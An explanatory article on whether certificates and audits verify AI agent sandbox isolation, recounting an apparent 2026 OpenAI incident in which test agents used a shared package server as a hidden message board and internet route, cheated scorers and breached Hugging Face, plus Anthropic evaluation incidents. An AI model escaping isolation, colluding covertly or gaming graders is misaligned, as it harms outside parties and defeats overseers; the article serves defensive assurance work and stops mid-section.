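# Certifying security claims about AI agent runtimes against their actual implementation

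## Agent runtimes, their security claims and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

An AI agent combines a language model with software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service. The agent runtime is the software and machines that execute those actions. It also limits which files the agent can read, which programs it can start and which other computers it can contact. Companies describe these limits in documentation, sales material and safety policies. A security claim is a statement by the maker about what its runtime prevents, under which conditions and against whom.

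Most people who rely on a security claim about an agent runtime cannot inspect the runtime themselves, so certification serves as a substitute. An assessor (a laboratory, audit firm or research organisation independent of the maker) checks the claim, and a certificate records that a named product or organisation met stated requirements. Governments and industries have long certified security products and aircraft software this way. Agent runtimes are harder to certify because the code inside them may come from a model that keeps searching for ways around obstacles, and because a single runtime usually combines parts from several suppliers. A certificate is useful only to the extent that the claim matches the code, settings and network connections in use. In the summer of 2026, the implementation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, differed from the claim, and agents under test broke into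 the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### One action, from the model to an outside service

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a broken program, and the repair needs a software library that the machine lacks. The harness, the program around the model, assembles the context from the task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. It sends this text to the model, which usually runs on separate servers. The model returns text that includes a request to run an install command, but the agent has not yet changed anything on any machine.

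The harness then accepts or refuses the request. It may check the command against an allowlist (a list of the only commands permitted), ask the user for approval, or pass the command to a second model for review, an option in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An accepted command runs in the sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code inside can reach.

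The install command opens a network connection to fetch the library, which creates egress, or traffic leaving the sandbox. A firewall, or a proxy server that makes requests on the sandbox's behalf, checks the destination against its rules and either forwards the traffic or drops it. The destination may also require a password or an access token, which the runtime keeps in a credential store. Some runtimes copy the token into the sandbox, where any code the agent runs can read it. Others have the proxy add the token outside the sandbox so that the code can't read it. The harness then adds the destination's response, which a stranger may have written, to the context, and the cycle starts again.

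Each of these parts can both enforce a limit and open a way around a limit that another part enforces. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes a research runtime that gave every run its own container with a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The runtime controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself, and many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules. An assessor who examined only the container would have missed the package server, the credential and the web cache, all of which mattered later.

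### What each class of sandbox trusts

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory, files and devices, which ordinary programs request through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls. In a conference talk on 1 July 2026, reported by the technology news site The Stack, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared sandboxes using the usual division into containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines. In security engineering, a design "trusts" a component if that component's failure would break the isolation.

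A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux namespaces hide other processes, filesystems and networks from them. Control groups cap their use of processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp can block selected system calls. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Their isolation therefore depends on that kernel, a very large program, and one exploitable flaw in it can expose the host and all the other containers.

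A user-space kernel adds a layer between the agent's code and the host kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, runs as a normal program. It intercepts many of the code's system calls and handles them itself, so fewer reach the host. Security then depends on gVisor and on the smaller part of the host kernel that gVisor still uses. An attacker would typically have to compromise gVisor and then find a way from there into the host.

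Small virtual machines, or microVMs, give each sandbox its own guest kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates from the host. Firecracker, an open-source project from Amazon, is the best-known example. Taking over the guest kernel does not by itself give an agent control of the host. This isolation still depends on the processor, the hypervisor that divides the machine, the program that manages each virtual machine, and the emulated disk and network devices. Bhardwaj argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor, but said that microVMs make escape harder, not impossible.

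The comparison covers only the isolation between the agent's code and the host machine, not the connections that the operator permits. A permitted route to a package server with a serious flaw is as dangerous from a microVM as from a container.

### Four kinds of claim, and ways to check them

A sentence such as "our agents run without internet access" can carry at least four different meanings:

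- Existence: the control is there. The runtime has a network filter, and the filter can block traffic.
- Default: the control is on unless someone turns it off, in the configuration that customers or staff really use.
- Coverage: the control stands on every route to the protected thing. For internet access, the routes include package servers, caches, name lookups and any neighbouring machine that has a connection of its own.
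- Resistance: the control withstands a stated attacker, with a stated level of skill, time and access.

A demonstration can show that a control exists. To show that it is on by default, an assessor has to read the settings of the running system, since the manual describes only the intended ones. Showing coverage requires a complete list of routes, and people tend to leave off those they do not think of as network access. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions an OpenAI agent that reached a remote chatbot in September 2026 through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Resistance is the hardest to show, because somebody at least as capable as the stated attacker has to try to break the control, and a failed attempt is evidence only about that attempt and others like it.

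Assessors and makers can produce or report such evidence in several ways, which buyers easily confuse. Testing means running the system and observing whether it behaves as claimed in the cases tried. An audit examines records, settings and working practices against set criteria and produces a report on a particular date or period. Certification is a third party's formal decision that a named product or organisation met stated requirements; it usually rests on tests or audits and adds no new evidence to them. In remote attestation, hardware signs a report of the software a machine started with, so that someone elsewhere can check it. (Accountants also use "attestation" to mean an auditor's report.) Remote attestation could confirm that a package server started with exactly the version its operator named, but it would give the same confirmation if that version contained an undiscovered flaw.

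### Stated and actual isolation at OpenAI

The runtime that failed was an internal one that OpenAI used to train models and measure their abilities. Its tests included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software weakness. To measure full ability, OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" with network access limited to installing packages through an internally hosted service. A week later, the company added that the environment had given the models no direct internet access.

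OpenAI intended many of its training and test environments to have no internet access, and agents working on different tasks to have no contact with one another. Both restrictions depended on Artifactory, a package server that all these agents could reach and that was connected to the internet so it could download packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left messages for one another by writing files to the server, then exploited flaws in it to make it send internet requests on their behalf.

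Agents had to find and exploit software flaws, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet, but at first they needed no flaw to contact each other. OpenAI stated that the agents built the original message board with the shared credential they had for installing packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added that, as its investigators understood it, the package server Artifactory "isn't explicitly designed" to keep the activity of different users apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If METR's reading is right, OpenAI was relying on the server for isolation between users that its maker had never offered, and a fully patched copy would have failed in the same way.

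Agents posted the first message on 12 May 2026, during a training run, and reached the internet through Artifactory by 26 May. Around then, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, the first internal observation on record. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

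It continued until the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory out of service late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff found signs that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. In the first minutes of 8 July (UTC, as in OpenAI's log), agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

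METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July, all "meant to be isolated from one another". They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the data for this count, and a small part of the traffic was missing. METR did much of the analysis with AI agents that it called often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where marked in the text. These limits don't put the basic finding in doubt, since METR had the messages themselves.

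The attack grew out of attempts to cheat by agents on the board, many of which had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false success. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on dozens of its production servers. They obtained internal credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories.

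Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems led to the investigation that uncovered the agents. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the forbidden traffic.

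OpenAI explained the delay by saying that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know the message board existed and did not see the significance of the contact between agents. Yet responders had identified a message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. The accounts are compatible if neither finding reached those leaders, and OpenAI has named weak escalation of early warnings as a contributing cause. An assessor who interviewed the responsible managers in early July would have received an honest but mistaken description of the runtime.

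### The incident sorted by kind of claim

According to OpenAI, an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, and the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory instead. A test of whether the controls blocked direct connections would have passed that day.

OpenAI's default protections were weaker than its public descriptions might have suggested. Bhardwaj's talk on 1 July presented microVMs as the company's approach to sandboxes. The technical report describes a research environment that used containers, and OpenAI did not require a microVM for every workload there until 20 July, after the breach. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company said that the current version would have alerted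 the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had by then improved the software using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions of its commercial products. If so, a reader could have learned very little about the research configuration from a certificate for the commercial one, even if both used the same model.

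The isolation claim, "no direct internet access", was accurate, but its coverage was too narrow because it left out the indirect route that the agents used. OpenAI likewise concluded in its technical report that cutting off direct access is insufficient when a workload can reach and exploit a shared service that has its own access.

OpenAI said that it had "tested and validated this sandbox" before agents chained together unknown flaws in the package service. A test that assumed the package service was trustworthy could have found no problems. The risks that OpenAI listed for the original controls were uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. An attacker that can discover new flaws in the supporting software is much stronger than that list suggests. OpenAI's redesign now assumes that such an attacker may compromise any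 single workload, service or machine, and it puts independent network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster.

Container isolation also failed, though this played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to the host machine. Bhardwaj had described this weakness of shared-kernel isolation. Green criticised OpenAI for rebuilding the server in July without fixing the flaw, which had been public for weeks.

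Outside experts soon blamed the design. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard called the environment "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said in the same article that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world altogether, though he admitted not knowing the details of the setup. Jason Keirstead of the company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the live package proxy was unnecessary, because people or other agents outside the sandbox could have placed approved packages in a read-only location. His proposal would have removed both the internet route and the shared writable space, but it would have been less convenient. He also said that the environment appeared to be unmonitored. According to the technical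 report, published a month later, the monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June, but the staff who looked into it let the run continue.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In six runs, Claude had reached the internet from the test environment of an outside partner, the security company Irregular, and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about it before the review.

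Anthropic itself noted that OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw, whereas Claude went through an open path. In the terms used above, Anthropic's claim failed at existence, because the barrier that the instructions described was absent. One attempted connection from inside the environment could have revealed this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real runs begin. It also asks them to phrase limits in the prompt as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. Anthropic thinks the false statement about the environment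 may also have led the models to doubt whether the systems they found were real.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. On 9 September it reported this incident and a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar or greater severity. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. It now judged that reasoning biased and some of the behaviour reckless, though it still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These findings are Anthropic's own, and the company has signed an agreement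 with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

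## What existing certificates and company documents establish

A buyer who wants to know whether a runtime isolates its agents must first decide whether the maker's existing documents show this. These may include an auditor's SOC 2 report, a certificate for the maker's management of AI, a certificate for the agent itself, or a published safety policy. Any of them can be honest and carefully prepared without including a test of the sandbox, so the buyer needs to find out who chose what the assessor checked and how the assessor checked it.

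### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accounting firm evaluates a company's controls over its information systems under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights called SOC 2 the de facto signal of trust in business software and said that purchasing departments demand the report but seldom examine the evidence behind it.

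The company's management does the first part of the work. It describes the system, including the infrastructure, software, people and procedures, and states what it has promised customers. It then lists the controls that it relies on to keep those promises and to meet the AICPA's trust services criteria. The criteria are broad requirements in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Almost every report covers security, and management decides whether to add the others. (Accountants call the shared security requirements the "common criteria", but these have no connection with the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products.)

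For each criterion, the AICPA gives "points of focus", examples of what a suitable control might address. A company's controls do not have to address every point, according to *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a guide from the accounting firm Baker Tilly. The company and its auditor judge whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

The auditor tests the listed controls by interviewing staff, watching or repeating procedures, or inspecting records and settings. If a control operates many times, the auditor tests a sample. For instance, if engineers made 400 changes to the production software in a year, the auditor might pick 25 and check whether each has a recorded approval.

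A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the description was fair and the controls suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), stressed that even a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security, since it covers only specific controls during a limited period. A report is "clean" if the auditor's opinion has no reservations. It may still list tests that a control failed, if the auditor judged that the company met the criteria overall.

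### How a clean report can leave the sandbox untested

Suppose a company sells a coding agent and promises that code the agent runs can connect only to destinations on the customer's allowlist. For its SOC 2 report, management lists the control "engineers review the firewall rules every quarter". The auditor asks for the records of two reviews, finds both signed and dated, and notes no exceptions. That result is accurate, but nobody has tried to open a connection from inside the sandbox. The rules the engineers approved might permit a package server with its own route to the internet, as OpenAI's rules did.

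Management could have listed a more useful control, such as a nightly automated test that tries to reach forbidden addresses from a fresh sandbox. The auditor would sample the results, and the report would contain evidence about isolation. SOC 2 allows such a control but does not require it. The security criteria include protection against threats from outside the system's boundary and restrictions on moving data out of it, which companies commonly meet with login controls, ordinary firewalls and encryption. An agent trying to escape its sandbox is a threat from inside the boundary, and management has to recognise that risk before any control will address it.

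Management's description also sets the limits of the examination. A company can describe its commercial service and leave out the machines on which it trains and tests models. It can also exclude a supplier, using what accountants call the carve-out method. If a cloud company runs the sandboxes, the report names that company and the kinds of control expected of it, and the buyer has to get the cloud company's own report to learn more. SOC 2 reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves. If turning on the network restrictions is one of them, the auditor can give a clean opinion on a product that ships with the restrictions off.

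Some controls operate only after a particular event, such as a security incident. If no such event occurs during the audit period, the auditor notes that it could not test the control. A company that has failed to notice an incident can honestly report none. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August, so a list of incidents requested by an auditor that spring would not have included it.

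Many companies also hire specialists for a penetration test, an authorised attack on their systems. A SOC 2 auditor normally confirms that the test took place and that the company dealt with the findings. Whether the specialists started inside an agent's sandbox depends on their instructions, so the buyer should also ask for the test report.

Of the four kinds of claim, a Type II report can be fair evidence for two, that a control exists and that staff kept it switched on. It is evidence of coverage only if management listed every route out of the sandbox, and of resistance only if somebody attacked the sandbox. To check a report, a buyer can look for the runtime in management's description and then for a control on sandbox egress in the auditor's table of tests. A SOC 2 badge on a website doesn't help, because the tests appear only in the full report, which companies usually share under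 a confidentiality agreement.

The AICPA is revising both sets of rules behind SOC 2 reports. In late October 2026 it opened a consultation on changes to the trust services criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed new criteria for management's description of the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Neither draft is in force, so for now buyers will receive reports written under the existing rules.

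### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Two newer schemes deal specifically with AI. The first, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard published in 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, compares them with a reference list in the standard, and records its reasons for any listed controls it leaves out. A certification body then checks that the management system meets the standard and that the organisation follows it. A certified company should have a process for considering the risk that an agent escapes, but the standard does not require anyone to attempt an escape.

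AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents. The software company UiPath already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it sought certification under AIUC-1. According to Schellman, its audit firm, UiPath wanted assurance about how the agents themselves behave. Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, likewise says that ISO/IEC 42001 covers high-level governance and AIUC-1 covers the security of the agents. Both firms have a commercial interest in customers buying both certifications.

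AIUC-1 is closer to a technical test than the other two schemes. A UiPath announcement carried by Shapefin describes independent audits and quarterly adversarial testing across more than 1,000 risk scenarios. UiPath was a founding technical contributor to the standard.

However, "adversarial testing" of an agent can mean two things. Testers can attack the agent, such as by planting instructions in a web page to see whether the agent obeys them. They can also attack the runtime from the agent's position, by running hostile code in the sandbox and trying to get out. The first kind of test doesn't show whether the sandbox would hold, even if the agent refuses every harmful request. A buyer using an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence of isolation should therefore ask which scenarios began inside the sandbox, what access the testers had, and whether they used the same configuration customers get.

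A company's certificate may also cover only one of its agents. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to have an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an internal agent that interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and summarises their expertise, CFO Dive reported. It is not evidence about KPMG's other agents, especially those that run code. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certification "evidence of rigor" but said it does not eliminate risk.

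| Scheme | Object assessed | Who chooses the controls | Technical test of isolation | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | A company's system, as management describes it | Management, to meet the AICPA's criteria | Only if management lists an isolation control, and then only its design | For a single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, over a period | Management, to meet the AICPA's criteria | Only if management lists an isolation control; the auditor samples evidence that it operated | Usually every year, for a period of three to twelve months |
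| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | The organisation, after its own risk assessment | None required | Yearly surveillance audits, with full recertification every three years |
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent or product | AIUC, through its standard | Adversarial tests of the agent; these cover isolation only if they include attempts to leave the sandbox | Adversarial tests every quarter |

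In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents, which they presented as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks involved (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 lets management choose all the controls, and the joint certification could help with this weakness if AIUC-1's requirements apply to the runtime as well as to the agent's answers. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, expects the full launch in early 2027.

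### The Delve allegations

Everything so far assumes that the auditor carried out the tests listed in the report. In 2026 a group of anonymous customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and similar audits, of arranging reports that listed tests nobody had carried out. Delve denies the accusation.

The dispute began in late December 2025, when several hundred customers received an anonymous email. It alleged that Delve had exposed a spreadsheet with links to confidential draft audit reports, and that Delve, not the auditors, was generating the reports. In March 2026 a group published its analysis of the leaked files in *Delve*, under the name DeepDelver (2026). The 575 leaked text files were 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for another standard, ISO 27001. One sentence about endpoint security software appeared word for word in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and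 another sentence, which contained a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

Shared sentences in companies' system descriptions are fairly weak evidence of fraud, because management is responsible for the description and can legitimately start from a supplier's template. The 493 matches show that nearly all the companies used the same template, and suggest that few adapted it carefully. They do not by themselves show that an auditor failed to test anything.

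The auditor's own part of the reports is harder to explain. DeepDelver found identical test procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Each stated that the auditor could not test how security incidents were handled because none had been reported, and the same word was missing from that sentence every time. Each also stated that no customer had left during the period and that no significant change had occurred in key roles. For a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks, every report gave a conclusion about the absence of incidents, which doesn't show whether the company was insured. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its system.

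DeepDelver compared some of these drafts with the final reports that customers had published, and the only difference it found in the text was the audit firm's digital signature. Yet according to DeepDelver, Delve told one customer that a draft was just a starting point. If the comparison is right and representative, the auditors either did no independent testing or did not record its results. DeepDelver published the leaked files so that others could repeat the analysis. But its members are anonymous, dissatisfied customers, and some of its wider claims, such as those about what particular managers knew, depend much more on inference than the text comparison does.

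In one of the leaked SOC 2 reports, Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, which DeepDelver thought largely accurate. But the auditor's tests were the same as in the other reports, and many of the security measures in the description had no test. The description also stated that the examination covered all five categories, while the tests covered only security. A buyer who read only the description would have formed a much better impression than the tests supported.

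Soon after the December email, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the email's claims were false, that their audit reports remained valid, and that human error had made the document public. In a video on 3 April 2026, Kaushik and co-founder Selin Kocalar blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", as MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. In a separate statement, Delve said that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. It offered customers a free new audit by another firm and a free penetration test. DeepDelver had also alleged that Delve steered most customers to a small set of audit firms. According to IANS, Delve responded that customers can choose their own auditors.

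The AICPA says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It will act against members if it finds they broke professional standards or were not enrolled in peer review, the system in which accounting firms check each other's work. It also refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. These powers concern accountants, so they do not reach a software vendor directly. The notice contains no finding against anyone, and the allegations remain unproven. If the compliance reports turn out to be false, customers could face legal trouble, since some handle American health records. The Tech noted that violations of the law protecting those records can carry up to ten years in prison.

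The Journal of Accountancy reported that practitioners warn promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten the credibility of the whole system, and the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work. The accountant Blake Oliver argued in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight has not kept up with demand, whether or not every allegation against Delve is accurate.

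### The case for checklist audits

There is still a good case for schemes like SOC 2. Without them, each buyer would have to question each supplier and judge the answers alone. A standard report lets a buyer compare suppliers under the same headings. A small company can also afford one, though it could hardly pay for a laboratory to examine its product under the Common Criteria. Preparing for the audit makes the company do work it might otherwise postpone, such as removing former employees' accounts, reviewing software changes and deciding who responds to an incident.

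These basic practices matter for agent runtimes too. In the OpenAI incident, early warnings neither stopped the test run nor reached the managers in charge. An auditor who sampled alerts and followed each one to a decision could have found this kind of weakness without knowing anything about sandbox escapes. Technical testers might well miss it, because they look for flaws in the software and rarely examine who reads the alerts.

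SOC 2 reports are less comparable than they look. They share a structure and use the same criteria, but each company chooses its own controls and decides which systems to include. One clean report might include nightly tests of sandbox egress while another covers only the customer database. Buyers can compare reports only by reading the tests, and those who most need a simple signal are the least likely to read them. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large customers never opened its report. Others asked for the underlying evidence, such as the penetration test, and the company could not produce it.

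Low prices also limit how much work an auditor can do. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually paid $6,000 for a package that was also to include ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all the money had gone to the penetration test, that would come to $30 an hour for the specialists. According to DeepDelver, the specialists never did the test, and Delve told the company that an automated scan was enough. This is one disputed account of one supplier, and it does not show what an honest audit normally costs. But a buyer should doubt that a package at that price includes skilled people trying for weeks to break out of a sandbox.

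Even Delve's accusers provide some support for the claim that audits make companies adopt basic practices. Each employee at DeepDelver's company spent about two hours on the required tasks, including half an hour securing a laptop and recording its settings. But the company passed its health-data assessment even though some laptops had no disk encryption. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve filled in false evidence for employees the company had forgotten to include. The benefit therefore depends on the auditor's willingness to fail a company, and the company usually chooses and pays its auditor.

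Lawyers writing in the Workplace Privacy Report drew a lesson from the Delve dispute for buyers who rely on SOC 2 reports, however the dispute ends. For agent runtimes, fraud is the smaller part of the problem. A buyer can avoid a dishonest auditor by checking the firm's licence and peer-review record, but even the most careful auditor will not test an isolation control that management left off the list of controls to audit. Checklist audits are useful evidence of how a company is run, but the buyer still needs other evidence about the sandbox.

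### What agent makers disclose about isolation and testing

If certification led makers to document their isolation, buyers could fill the gap from public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often they can. It records 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, drawn from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. Staufer, Feng and colleagues asked the companies for corrections but did not test the agents. They found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, for 25 of the 30.

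Information about isolation was much scarcer. The survey found documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for 9 of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Of the 13 agents for business workflows, 7 let customers set up safeguards but had no documented sandboxing or containment. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions.

Outside testing was even rarer, with Staufer and colleagues finding it documented for only 3 agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about it for 23. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Eighteen agents had a programme through which outsiders could report security flaws, in some cases for a reward. Such a programme can bring in useful findings, but a buyer cannot tell from it whether anyone has examined the sandbox.

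These counts include only sandboxing that companies have disclosed, so the real number of sandboxed agents is probably higher than nine. A company may isolate its agents well and say nothing about it, or describe the design only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Only four companies gave the researchers substantive comments, so most did not help correct the record. The survey is also a year old, and the market changes quickly. Still, buyers cannot check isolation that is undocumented, so it has much the same value to them as none until the maker provides evidence.

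Business agents relied most on compliance and disclosed the least about safety, evaluation and social impact. Across eight items on these topics, information was missing in 66% of cases for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues concluded that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, and rarely through tests of the agent.

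HubSpot, which makes the Breeze agents, lists SOC 2 among its compliance credentials. An outside firm, PacketLabs, had also carried out a penetration test, but the survey found no published methodology or results for it. Breeze works mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues described as a natural sandbox that limits outside effects. That may be a fair description, but it depends on which tools a customer connects. A customer who adds a tool for sending email or calling web services changes the sandbox's boundary, and the SOC 2 report will not reflect the change. HubSpot cannot foresee every such setup, and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither has a full view of the agent that runs.

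Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, had even less documentation. It carries out users' tasks without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent requires for sensitive actions. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no outside testing and no containment beyond defences against prompt injection, in which text on a web page gives the agent hostile instructions. Security researchers had found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025, including some that let attackers extract data from connected services. For ChatGPT's agent, the survey found a published description of a hosted virtual computer and a sandboxed terminal with limited network access, which is specific enough for an assessor to test.

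### What safety frameworks commit companies to

The largest AI developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares these frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores each on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by borrowing from each other's frameworks.

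In this assessment, "containment" means security measures that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Containment and agent isolation both depend on controlling what leaves a company's machines, but a company could protect its model files well and still let an agent reach the internet. The assessment covers containment under risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. Under the benchmark, companies should set a measurable level of risk at which a measurable level of protection becomes compulsory. An outsider could then check whether the protection was in place when required.

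Most frameworks gave an outsider little to check. Companies often promised to develop protections later, or reserved the right to act "as appropriate". Measures against loss of control, the category closest to agents breaking out of a test environment, were especially thin, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. An outside verifier of containment would therefore often have to work out what the company had promised before testing anything.

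Stelling and colleagues also found mechanisms for independent oversight largely absent inside the companies. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

The scores measure what the documents contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, that scoring involves judgement, and that a company's actual practice may differ from its documents. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, yet the company ran tests in environments that were mistakenly open to the internet.

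Frameworks carry some legal weight that a sales page lacks. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their approach to models used only inside the company, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. That could make a precise containment commitment enforceable even for a research runtime that no customer sees. However, Stelling and colleagues noted that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Until that is settled, the law may discourage precision, because a company that promises a specific, testable boundary is easier to fine than one that promises appropriate safeguards.

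## Writing a testable claim with the Common Criteria

A company that wants outsiders to check its isolation must describe that isolation in terms a test could contradict. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), sets out how to write such a description and how a laboratory checks a product against it. Six governments, including those of the United States, Germany and France, created it from older standards in the 1990s so that a company selling to several governments would need only one evaluation. Most certified products are components such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards.

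Tarn is a fictional runtime that a company hosts for its customers' coding agents. Each agent runs in its own microVM. It installs software libraries from a package service that the company also runs, and a firewall checks all other traffic leaving the microVM. The company writes in its documentation that "agents have no internet access". A customer could reasonably take this to mean that an agent has no way to reach an outside computer. The engineers may have meant only that the firewall drops direct connections. If a tester got out through the package service, the customer and the company could argue indefinitely about whether the claim had failed.

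### From the product to the certificate

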